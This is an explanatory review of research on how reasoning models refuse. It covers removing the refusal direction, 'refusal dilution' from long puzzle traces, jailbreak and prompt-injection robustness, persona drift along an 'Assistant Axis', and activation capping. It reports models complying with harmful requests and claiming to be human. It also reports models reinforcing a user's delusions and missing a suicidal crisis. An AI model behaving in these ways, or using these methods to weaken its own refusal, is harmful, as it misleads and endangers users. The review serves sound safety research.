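Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful instruction has a component of 6.4 along v, and the average harmless one has 1.4. A new prompt with activation (2, 3) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, a little closer to the harmless average. To remove the direction, the researchers subtract 3.6 times v, which leaves (−0.16, 0.12). The component along v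 is now zero, and the part of the activation at right angles to v is unchanged.

Each layer and token position gives a different direction. Zhao and colleagues chose layer 25 of 40 and the fourth token from the end because removing the direction found there reduced refusals the most. Removing it raised Qwen3-14B's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests lowered compliance from 94% to 1%. Choosing the most effective direction exaggerates these effects somewhat, but changes of 80 and 93 points are too large for that to matter much. In this model, the direction clearly influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

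Other reasoning models seem to depend less on a single direction. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tried the same kind of removal on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in chat models without a reasoning trace. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tests, so the direction must have carried something besides refusal. One of the four, Qwen3-8B, is a smaller relative of Qwen3-14B, so part of the contrast may come from differences in how the two teams selected their directions.

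### Refusal dilution

Removing a direction by hand shows that a model needs it to refuse, but not whether long reasoning has a similar effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues placed the same puzzle before harmless instructions, openly harmful ones, and harmful ones in less obvious wording. They had Qwen3-14B reason about the puzzle, cut off its reasoning at six lengths from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, and measured the refusal component at each length.

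The component was close to zero in the early layers and became pronounced after about layer 15. It fell as the trace grew for both kinds of harmful instruction, most strongly in the late layers, but changed little for harmless instructions. The researchers saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They call the effect *refusal dilution*. As the model writes more about the puzzle, the harmful words get a smaller share of its attention, until the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

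This is the paper's best test of length, because the puzzle and the request stay the same while only the trace grows. The harmless instructions are a weaker control than they seem, because their refusal component is low by construction and has less room to fall. The measured component could also fall without the model becoming less likely to refuse. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless instructions, presumably without a long puzzle in front of them, and Qwen3-14B may represent refusal slightly differently after 47,000 tokens of other material. Plotting actual refusals at the same six lengths would show whether they also become less frequent.

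Zhao and colleagues also measured the ratio of attention weight on the harmful instruction to attention weight on the puzzle in the prompt, for traces of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. This ratio fell as the trace grew, especially in layers 15 to 35.

The falling ratio points to distraction more than to length. As with the longer prompts in verse, a longer trace leaves less attention for everything else, but that alone need not change the ratio. Suppose the model gives 10% of its attention to the request and 20% to the puzzle, a ratio of 0.5. If the new text takes half of the attention from each, the shares drop to 5% and 10%, but the ratio is still 0.5. It falls only if the request loses proportionally more than the puzzle does, as one would expect if the model is busy solving the puzzle.

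Finally, the researchers intervened on attention heads, the units within each layer that calculate separate attention weights. They selected 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently as the trace grew. Switching off heads from this selection reduced the refusal component more than switching off the same number of random heads, and the selected heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in later layers. The charts show the effect of switching off six heads at a time. These heads evidently help to sustain the refusal signal, but the experiment does not establish whether long reasoning weakens refusal by shifting their attention away from the request. One could test this by restoring their attention to the request after a long trace and checking whether the refusals return.

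### Length, distraction or the form of the request

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini has a setting for reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues tried their attack on 50 harmful requests at three settings, and it succeeded for 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. They conclude that raising the effort doesn't reliably make the model more robust.

The sample is too small to rank the settings. The standard error of a proportion p from n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 requests per setting, this is 6.3 percentage points for the setting at 72%, and 6.0 and 6.6 points for the other two. The largest gap between settings is 8 points, or four requests out of 50. If the samples are treated as independent, its standard error is about 9 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to 26 points. High effort could therefore have helped considerably or done slight harm. An 80% chance of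 detecting a true difference of 8 points would have required nearly 500 requests at each setting.

The 72% at minimal effort is more informative than the ranking. If the model reasoned only briefly at this setting, most of the attack's success did not require a long trace, though Zhao and colleagues caution that the effort setting may not control trace length exactly. The attack also changed how the prompt presented the harmful request, which may explain much of the attack's success.

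*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* helps separate the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of leaving its harmful aim unstated. Its main comparison covered 15 models and 100 harmful requests, with up to 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. When the request was explicit, the average share of safe replies was 100% with no added text and 95% with 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was the clear exception, dropping from 100% to 55%. When the models had to infer the aim, the average was 52% to 60% with no added text, depending on how much inference the task required, and 40% to 45% with 64,000 tokens.

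So a long prompt hardly makes most of these models less likely to refuse a plain request. Length made a moderate difference when the form of the request had already weakened refusal. But these models only had to read the surrounding text, not solve a puzzle, and text that a model writes itself may affect it differently from text the user supplies.

None of these experiments fully separates the three explanations. An experiment that did would combine both plain and indirect requests with either a puzzle or the same amount of text to read, and vary the length of the reasoning trace in each combination. If the puzzle reduced refusals of plain requests more than the added text did at equal length, distraction would be the better explanation. If only indirect requests were affected, the problem would be closer to the one with verse, where the model understands the request but does not treat it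 as something to refuse.

### Evidence that more reasoning helps

Nine months before Zhao and colleagues released their paper, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported nearly the opposite result in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini while varying inference-time compute, the amount of computing a model uses to produce an answer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker had filled with attempts to make it give a wrong answer. A longer block made the attack more likely to work, but for a block of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Results were similar when the attacker planted instructions on a web page. The researchers had not trained the models against any of these attacks.

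People also found the models harder to break at higher reasoning settings. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11 attempts for each success at the lowest level, 16 or 17 at the three middle levels, and about 23 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. Out of 80 such prompts, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The 17-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but success rates at the top three levels were practically the same.

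The benefit was much less clear when the rule itself was vague. When the requests were for help with misuse, an automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the attacker could rephrase a request so that a general, informative answer no longer clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The judge still counted such answers as successes. Their example, a request about plagiarism that got a bland overview of the subject, supports this explanation. But in one of these experiments they noticed the ambiguity only after looking more closely at replies that seemed to show no benefit, so the explanation needs an independent test.

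Zaremba and colleagues also found an early sign of the problem that Zhao and colleagues describe. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases with a typical amount of reasoning. They call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that an attacker could provoke it deliberately.

This does not contradict the average benefit, because the researchers chose the setting, while the length of a trace also depended on the prompt. Students who spend longest on an exam question often get it wrong because the question is hard, so their errors don't show that they should have spent less time on it. A confusing prompt could likewise cause both a long trace and a failure. To find out whether the extra length does harm, researchers have to vary it while keeping the prompt fixed.

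In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this with 12 open models. They varied the length of the reasoning trace from 100 to 16,000 tokens, either cutting the model off at the limit or prompting it to continue. With more reasoning, the models got better at ignoring planted instructions and at keeping a secret in their prompt. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest traces and 75% with the longest. In both tasks, the prompt included explicit instructions about what to protect against. The models refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate whatever the trace length, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% throughout.

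This conflicts with the pilot on s1-32B, where longer reasoning about harmful instructions coincided with a large rise in compliance. The two studies used different models and methods, and Wu and colleagues lengthened the traces without asking for thorough work in the prompt. Their result is better evidence of the effect of length alone because it covers more models and changes fewer things at once. It suggests that length alone has very little effect on compliance with plain harmful requests.

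Longer reasoning looked clearly worse when Wu and colleagues examined the traces instead of the final answers. For harmful requests, the share of traces without harmful content fell by 20% to 40% as traces grew. This is partly because more text gives more chances for harmful content to appear, as does drawing many replies to one request. If every token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, a trace of 100 tokens does so 1% of the time and a trace of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. In real traces the risk varies from token to token, but adding text can never remove harmful content already there. Harmful content in traces matters most for open models, whose users can read the whole trace.

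### When reasoning should help and when it should not

Zaremba and colleagues list several conditions for a safe reply. The model must distinguish instructions from other text, a rule must cover the case, and the model must know that rule and apply it to the case. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with applying the rule. A model that mistakes a planted instruction for a genuine one, or has no clear rule to consult, won't necessarily do better by reasoning longer.

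In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) add the hypothesis that extra computing helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. They compared three models that take images and text and had different amounts of training on manipulated images. Each model had to describe an image whose pixels an attacker had altered to produce a particular reply, and some prompts included an explicit instruction to ignore the attack.

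The instruction made the attacker's task much harder on the model with the most such training, had little effect on the model with a moderate amount, and had no useful effect on the model with none. Apparently, a model has to process an unfamiliar input correctly before it can apply a rule to it. The figures come from only two runs per condition. Almost all of the paper's evidence concerns images, so applying it to text is conjecture.

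The hypothesis would explain why longer reasoning might not help a model respond safely to a request in a strange form. It does not explain the puzzle results so easily, because logic puzzles and plainly worded harmful requests are both familiar. The puzzle experiments differ from the arithmetic and planted-instruction tasks in the content of the trace. Models used the extra reasoning to work on the puzzle, whereas in the other tasks they could use it to decide which instructions to follow.

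More reasoning should therefore help when a clear rule applies and the model uses the extra reasoning to apply it. It should make little difference to a plain harmful request the model already recognises. Reasoning is most likely to do harm, if it does any, when nearly all of the trace concerns something else. The GPT-5-mini results neither support nor refute this, because they measure the effort setting and not what the model reasoned about.

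### Where in the trace the decision falls

A chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its reply. A reasoning model could decide at any point in its trace, and the effect of a long puzzle may depend on when it does.

Yamaguchi and colleagues first checked that the trace affects whether a model complies. For 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, they generated five traces from each model and five replies from each trace, then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace fully determined the outcome, all replies from the same trace would get the same score, even when scores for the request as a whole varied widely. Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. For gpt-oss-20b, the completed trace almost fully determined the outcome.

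They then looked for the point in the trace that determined whether the model complied. They did this for two of the models, using 32 requests per model for which the trace made the most difference. They cut each trace after each successive sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the traces of a larger one, the first few sentences largely determined the outcome, and often the first was enough. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. One treated the question as the model's own to work out, and the other remarked that someone was asking it. No simple rule predicted the outcome, though, because another opening that resembled the compliant one mostly led to refusals. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained to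 imitate the same larger model.

In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about written safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. The training may explain this, but gpt-oss-20b is also much larger, and Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes by comparing only two models.

The finding suggests another reason why a puzzle might weaken refusal. If the opening of a trace often decides the outcome, a puzzle could work by making the model begin with the puzzle instead of an assessment of the request. A short puzzle would then work nearly as well as a long one. Length could matter more for a model like gpt-oss-20b, where the outcome is settled gradually. Neither prediction has been tested directly.

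In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different turning point, at the very end of the trace. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it will refuse, and applied it at every position in the trace. In reasoning models with poor safety records, the estimated probability of refusal rose to about the same level as in safer models, stayed there, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where fixed marker text closes the trace. Safer models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3's reasoning version, showed little or no drop.

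On this account, the unsafe models recognise the harm and keep the refusal signal for most of the trace, but something suppresses it just before the reply. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal. Turning off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% in the poorly aligned models. The heads that Zhao and colleagues found have the opposite effect, since turning them off weakens the refusal signal. Yin and colleagues also used the size of the drop to choose examples for further safety training. Training on 1.7% of the usual data, chosen this way, improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

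A sudden drop at the end and gradual dilution could both occur in the same model, since the two teams measured different things. The traces in the probe experiments concerned the harmful request itself, while those in the dilution experiments concerned a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues also took only one measurement per trace, at the last input token, so their method could not reveal a change within a trace. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals. This result is consistent with the low compliance of s1-32B in the minimal condition and does not require dilution.

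Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on the last token of each example, so its readings in the middle of a trace are extrapolations. The intervention on attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed the models' behaviour.

### One mechanism or several

If every jailbreak worked by weakening the same refusal signal, developers could monitor that signal and catch attacks they had never seen. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a signal carries over from one kind of attack to another. They applied 35 kinds of attack to 300 harmful requests and recorded how five open models responded. Their total of 10,800 attempts probably includes the 300 unaltered requests.

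Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new attacks of kinds already in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful kinds of attack out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the missing kind averaged under 70% for most models and often fell below 50%. The probes transferred fairly well only for Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety training.

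Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. They also used the probes to alter the models' activations, and the nonlinear probes changed compliance more than the linear ones did. This is some evidence against the idea that a single direction in the activations explains refusal.

The failure to transfer may have a less interesting explanation. Most of the attacks rarely worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median kind of attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the kind of attack and predicting that kind's usual outcome. It would then fail on an unfamiliar kind even if all of the attacks weakened the same signal. The interventions show that the probes picked up something that influences behaviour, but they don't show that each attack has a separate mechanism from beginning to end.

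The results are also compatible with different kinds of prompt leaving the refusal component too low for different reasons. Verse may keep a model from registering that a request is harmful, while a puzzle may draw its attention elsewhere. Later research that Yamaguchi and colleagues cite complicates this picture. It found several distinct refusal directions with similar effects, and evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model might therefore recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse it, as the abrupt drop at the end of some traces suggests.

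Measuring the refusal component for all 35 kinds of attack in the same models could decide the matter. If it fell whenever an attack succeeded, the attacks would share a last step even though they start differently. If some attacks succeeded while the component stayed high, a monitor of this direction alone would miss them. None of the five models that Kirch and colleagues tested is a reasoning model. The comparison would also have to include models that write a trace, because their refusal can weaken long after the prompt has ended.

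## Conversations about the model's own nature

A question about whether a language model has experiences usually contains nothing to refuse, and the model can easily answer it in ordinary prose. But such a question can change the character the model plays. Two well-known episodes show how far a model can move from its default character in a long conversation.

In early 2023, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose tried Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a two-hour conversation in which the replies became increasingly bizarre. The chatbot told Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

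The second episode, which is better documented, comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations tend to fall into, and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

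Length mattered. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began.

The same system card includes interviews with Claude Opus 4 by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the welfare of AI systems. The model's default answers expressed uncertainty about whether it was conscious. But small differences in prompting could produce either a claim that it was a person or a denial that described it as sophisticated pattern matching. Nobody can check these claims against a known answer, but because they change with the wording of the question, they are not a stable account of the model.

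None of this shows what happens inside a model when its character changes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that directly in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They call it *persona drift* when a model slips from its usual character and behaves in ways untypical of it.

### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation, and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies for each role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, since a diplomat and a cynic should answer that differently. A judge model labelled each reply as fully in the role, partly in it or not in it.

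They then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the replies to get a list of numbers for each role, called a role vector. They kept full and partial role-playing separate, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

Lu and colleagues looked for the main differences among the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, the direction of greatest spread ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along this direction were very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The other directions were less similar.

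Lu and colleagues located the default character by asking the same 240 questions with neutral instructions or none. It lay almost at the end of this main direction, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions it was fairly average, at least 0.27 from either end.

The *Assistant Axis* measures closeness to this default. Lu and colleagues calculated it as a difference of means, much as other researchers calculate the refusal direction:

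Assistant Axis = average activation in default replies − average of the vectors for fully played roles

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation onto this axis, and a high value means the model is close to its default. The axis points in roughly the same direction as the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models because the main component might represent something else in them.

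A single number leaves out much of the variation in the models' activations, since even all the components of the role vectors together account for only 19% to 34% of it when the models answer ordinary chat messages. The rest probably has more to do with a reply's topic and sentence structure.

### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis influences behaviour by steering the models, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis at a middle layer while the models write their replies. They picked 50 roles close to the default, such as lawyer and researcher, which the models normally take on while still identifying themselves as AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?"

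When the researchers steered away from the default, all three models became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen most often claimed to be human. When asked where it came from while acting as an economist, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma adopted nonhuman identities more often than human ones, and Llama adopted both about equally often. Under stronger steering, the models often switched to a mystical, theatrical style.

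This style resembles the later stages of the conversations between copies of Claude, so those conversations may have involved a similar movement. But Lu and colleagues did not test Claude, and two texts can sound alike for different reasons. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. This would explain why the conversations converge, but not why they converge on a mystic instead of the helpful assistant one would expect.

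The axis also affects harmful replies. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply and then asked a harmful question. The models answered 65% to 89% of the questions harmfully when playing the character, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without it. Steering towards the default considerably reduced the harmful rate, mostly because the models discussed the topic but answered harmlessly. Outright refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. Steering in the opposite direction raised the harmful rate a little, until the text began to degrade.

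Lu and colleagues also tested whether post-training creates the axis. They took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants, more traits such as friendliness, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Evidently, the axis builds on helpful human characters that the models had learned in pretraining.

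This agrees with the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out one character from those a base model can represent. The support isn't fully independent, because Jack Lindsey is an author of both papers. Role vectors from the base and trained versions of Gemma are also nearly identical, but this is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers had both models process the same replies, which the trained model had written.

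### Which conversations cause drift

The main experiment used no jailbreaks or assigned roles. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each area they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 playing the user, to make sure that the results didn't depend on one model's habits. People also read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural.

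The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within their default range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users.

The researchers also grouped individual user messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the lowest and highest positions. Four kinds of message led to low positions:

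- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, for example by accusing it of hiding behind its training
- demanding a description of what its experience is like
- asking for text in a particular author's voice
- confiding something emotionally painful

Technical questions, practical instructions, editing and clearly limited tasks kept the models close to their default. One technical question asked whether setting negative eigenvalues to zero and renormalising would bias a reconstruction, which is harder than anything in the list above, so difficulty alone did not cause the drift. People ask assistants hard technical questions, whereas demanding that a model describe its inner life invites it to speak as someone else.

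This doesn't contradict the experiments with long puzzles, because they measured the refusal direction and not the Assistant Axis. A model working on a logic puzzle could stay firmly in its default character while its refusal signal weakened. A request that draws a reply in verse might move a model along the axis, since "poet" was among the roles least similar to the default in both Gemma and Qwen, but Lu and colleagues did not test harmful requests in verse.

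Philosophical questions may have this effect because of how developers train models to talk about themselves. A researcher who spoke to Understanding AI pointed out that some assistants learn to deny having preferences even though they show preferences in practice. This could create a tension in the assistant character that makes it easier for the model to switch to a character that claims to be conscious. To test this, researchers would need to compare models trained to deny inner states with models trained to express uncertainty about them.

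The simulated users are a more immediate concern. Language models played the users, and two models talking about consciousness is close to the situation in which the copies of Claude ended up exchanging spiral emoji, so some of the drift could have started on the user's side. People may also change the subject, get bored or leave, and they seldom come with a prepared topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a study with human participants would be needed to confirm the trend.

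### Does the default wear away?

Persona drift is easy to picture as a gradual process in which each turn moves the model a little further from where it started. Understanding AI describes a mechanism that would have this effect. Once a model has given one out-of-character reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, which makes another such reply more likely.

Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message predicts the position of the next reply and the change in position since the previous reply. They converted about 15,000 messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression. The latest message predicted the next reply's position well, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but R² was only 0.10 for the change in position.

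Each message predicted the model's position better than it predicted the change from the previous position. This suggests that the model takes up a new position in response to each message rather than being pushed some distance from its last one. A conversation about consciousness probably stays far from the default because the user keeps sending messages about consciousness.

An R² of 0.10 is roughly what one would expect on this account. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, the rest is random, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5 because people tend to stay on one subject. If the variance of the position is 1, the change in position has a variance of 2 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) + 2 × 0.35 = 1.35. The latest message explains 0.65 × (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.16 of this, so R² is about 0.12, even though the previous position has no influence.

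However, the regression cannot show that history is irrelevant. Lu and colleagues point out that what a user writes in the tenth turn depends on the nine before it, so the latest message already reflects some of the history. A conversation can still escalate gradually if the model's replies encourage the user to send more extreme messages.

One of their case studies shows a model recovering. They told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position dropped sharply. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough of these requests, Qwen returned to its default range and refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered such questions before. This is only one conversation, but Qwen could not have recovered if the erosion were permanent.

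To separate the effect of a conversation's history from that of the latest message, researchers need to put the same message after different histories. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with records of 57 long sessions in which people had used coding agents for real work. They copied each conversation at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

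On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. A model that had previously said it had no preferences might now name Python and explain why. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the particular course of the work mattered little. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, although a placebo exchange also seemed to help.

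Conversation history therefore affects the answers to some questions, but the effect is not gradual erosion either. The results also qualify the finding that coding keeps models near their default. Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model itself. A model could behave like a standard assistant throughout a coding session and still be more likely to express a preference when asked.

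The size of the shift depends on the questions. Ding and colleagues based their main analysis on five questions about the model as a programmer, and the full set of 25 questions gave smaller shifts for 22 of the 23 models. Their scoring also counts naming a favourite language as a departure from the trained default, which is accurate for many models, but most users would hardly consider such an answer a failure.

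### Drift and harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models.

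The position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (0.39² and 0.52²). The role explains much of the rest. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the default were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Leaving the default therefore seems to allow harmful behaviour but not guarantee it.

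Drift can even lead away from harm. Anthropic found the spiritual pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety audits of Claude Opus 4, even though the model had specific tasks in these tests. In one audit, where the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, the model began by laying out a criminal network and ended by writing short Buddhist phrases. It had clearly left its usual character by the end, but the dangerous behaviour came at the beginning.

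The correlation also comes from roles that the researchers assigned, so it doesn't establish that a model that drifts while discussing its consciousness becomes equally willing to help with a crime. In the case studies of spontaneous drift, the model did a different kind of harm by endorsing whatever the user already believed or felt.

In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." In another, Llama presented itself as having a special bond with a distressed user and then failed to recognise signs of a suicidal crisis. In both conversations, the model's position fell as the replies got worse. The researchers selected these cases to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate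 how often it occurs.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Understanding AI describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. Over several weeks, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, falsely persuaded him that his mathematical ideas could break all known encryption. Persona drift may have contributed, but a model that tends to agree with its users could have produced the same replies without any change of character. Nobody measured the model's activations, so the two explanations can't be distinguished.

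### Setting a floor

If distance from the default makes harmful replies more likely, keeping a model near its default should make them rarer. Constant steering can do this but may also damage useful abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which changes the activations only when their projection onto the Assistant Axis is too low. At each chosen layer, it applies the formula

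h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, h · v is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed, despite the word "capping".

Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 = −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activation and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays the same.

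As with removing the refusal direction, the rest of the activation stays the same, so the model's other representations at that layer are unaffected.

The researchers tried different floors and layers on Qwen and Llama. The best floor was the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of default and in-character replies. The intervention worked only when they applied it to several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The floor was about equal to the average projection of default replies, so some ordinary replies probably fell below it and changed slightly.

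Capping reduced harmful answers to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without a measured loss of ability. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Both figures are relative to the jailbreaks' original success rate of 65% to 89%, so a 60% reduction would leave a rate of about 26% to 35%. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still many times higher than for the same questions without a jailbreak.

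The reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the floor and the layers based on results from these jailbreaks and apparently used the same 1,100 prompts to report the effect.

Four benchmarks tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some capping settings slightly improved the scores. None of the benchmarks tested fiction or role-playing, where one would most expect capping to make responses worse, because a novelist may legitimately want a convincing villain. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the default, so capping would presumably affect the responses to them. Under capping, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it redirected or refused the unethical requests.

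Lu and colleagues also replayed the conversations about delusion and distress with capping switched on. The models then hedged about AI consciousness, encouraged users to contact other people and recognised the suicidal crisis. However, each replay used the user's original messages, which were responses to the uncapped model. A real user who got more cautious replies might have written something different.

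### Other languages and newer models

The axis itself has replicated well. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed it for Qwen using only 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between their English version and the published axis was 0.964, about as high as between two of their own runs.

They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so chance variation doesn't explain the low Swahili figure. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one.

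This creates a practical problem for capping, because a floor calibrated on English would alter ordinary, harmless replies in every other language tested. On average, Qwen's default replies were above the floor that Lu and colleagues had set in English but below it in all 30 other languages, with the largest gaps in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether capping would make those replies worse.

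They also tested steering with translated role-playing jailbreaks in nine languages. The share of clearly harmful answers was 51% without steering, 23% with strong steering towards the default and 58% with steering away from it. This confirms the original effect beyond English. The language the axis came from made surprisingly little difference. When they steered away from the default, a language's own axis produced only about 2 percentage points more harmful answers than the English axis. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no person checked them, so translation errors could explain some of the differences between languages.

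*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculated the axis for newer model families, including Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and Gemma 4, while studying why models defer to sources that seem authoritative. If this deference were part of the assistant character, removing the axis should have reduced it, but the deference changed by about one percentage point at most. A model can thus be too compliant for reasons unrelated to its position on the axis.

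*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis, but only as a measuring scale and not as the one true direction of the assistant character. Its results suggest that models distinguish the assistant from a role partly with the same machinery that distinguishes the assistant from a story, so the axis might partly measure how literary a text is. That would give a less dramatic explanation of some of the drift. Conversations about feelings and consciousness use more literary language than conversations about code, so the model's position on the axis would fall even if its character stayed the same.

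The steering and capping experiments show that the axis measures more than style, since changing the models' positions on it also changed how often they answered harmfully. But the experiments don't show how much of a model's movement along the axis in an ordinary philosophical conversation is a change of character rather than style. Researchers could find out by having a model discuss consciousness in dry textbook language and computer code in mystical language, then comparing its positions on the axis.

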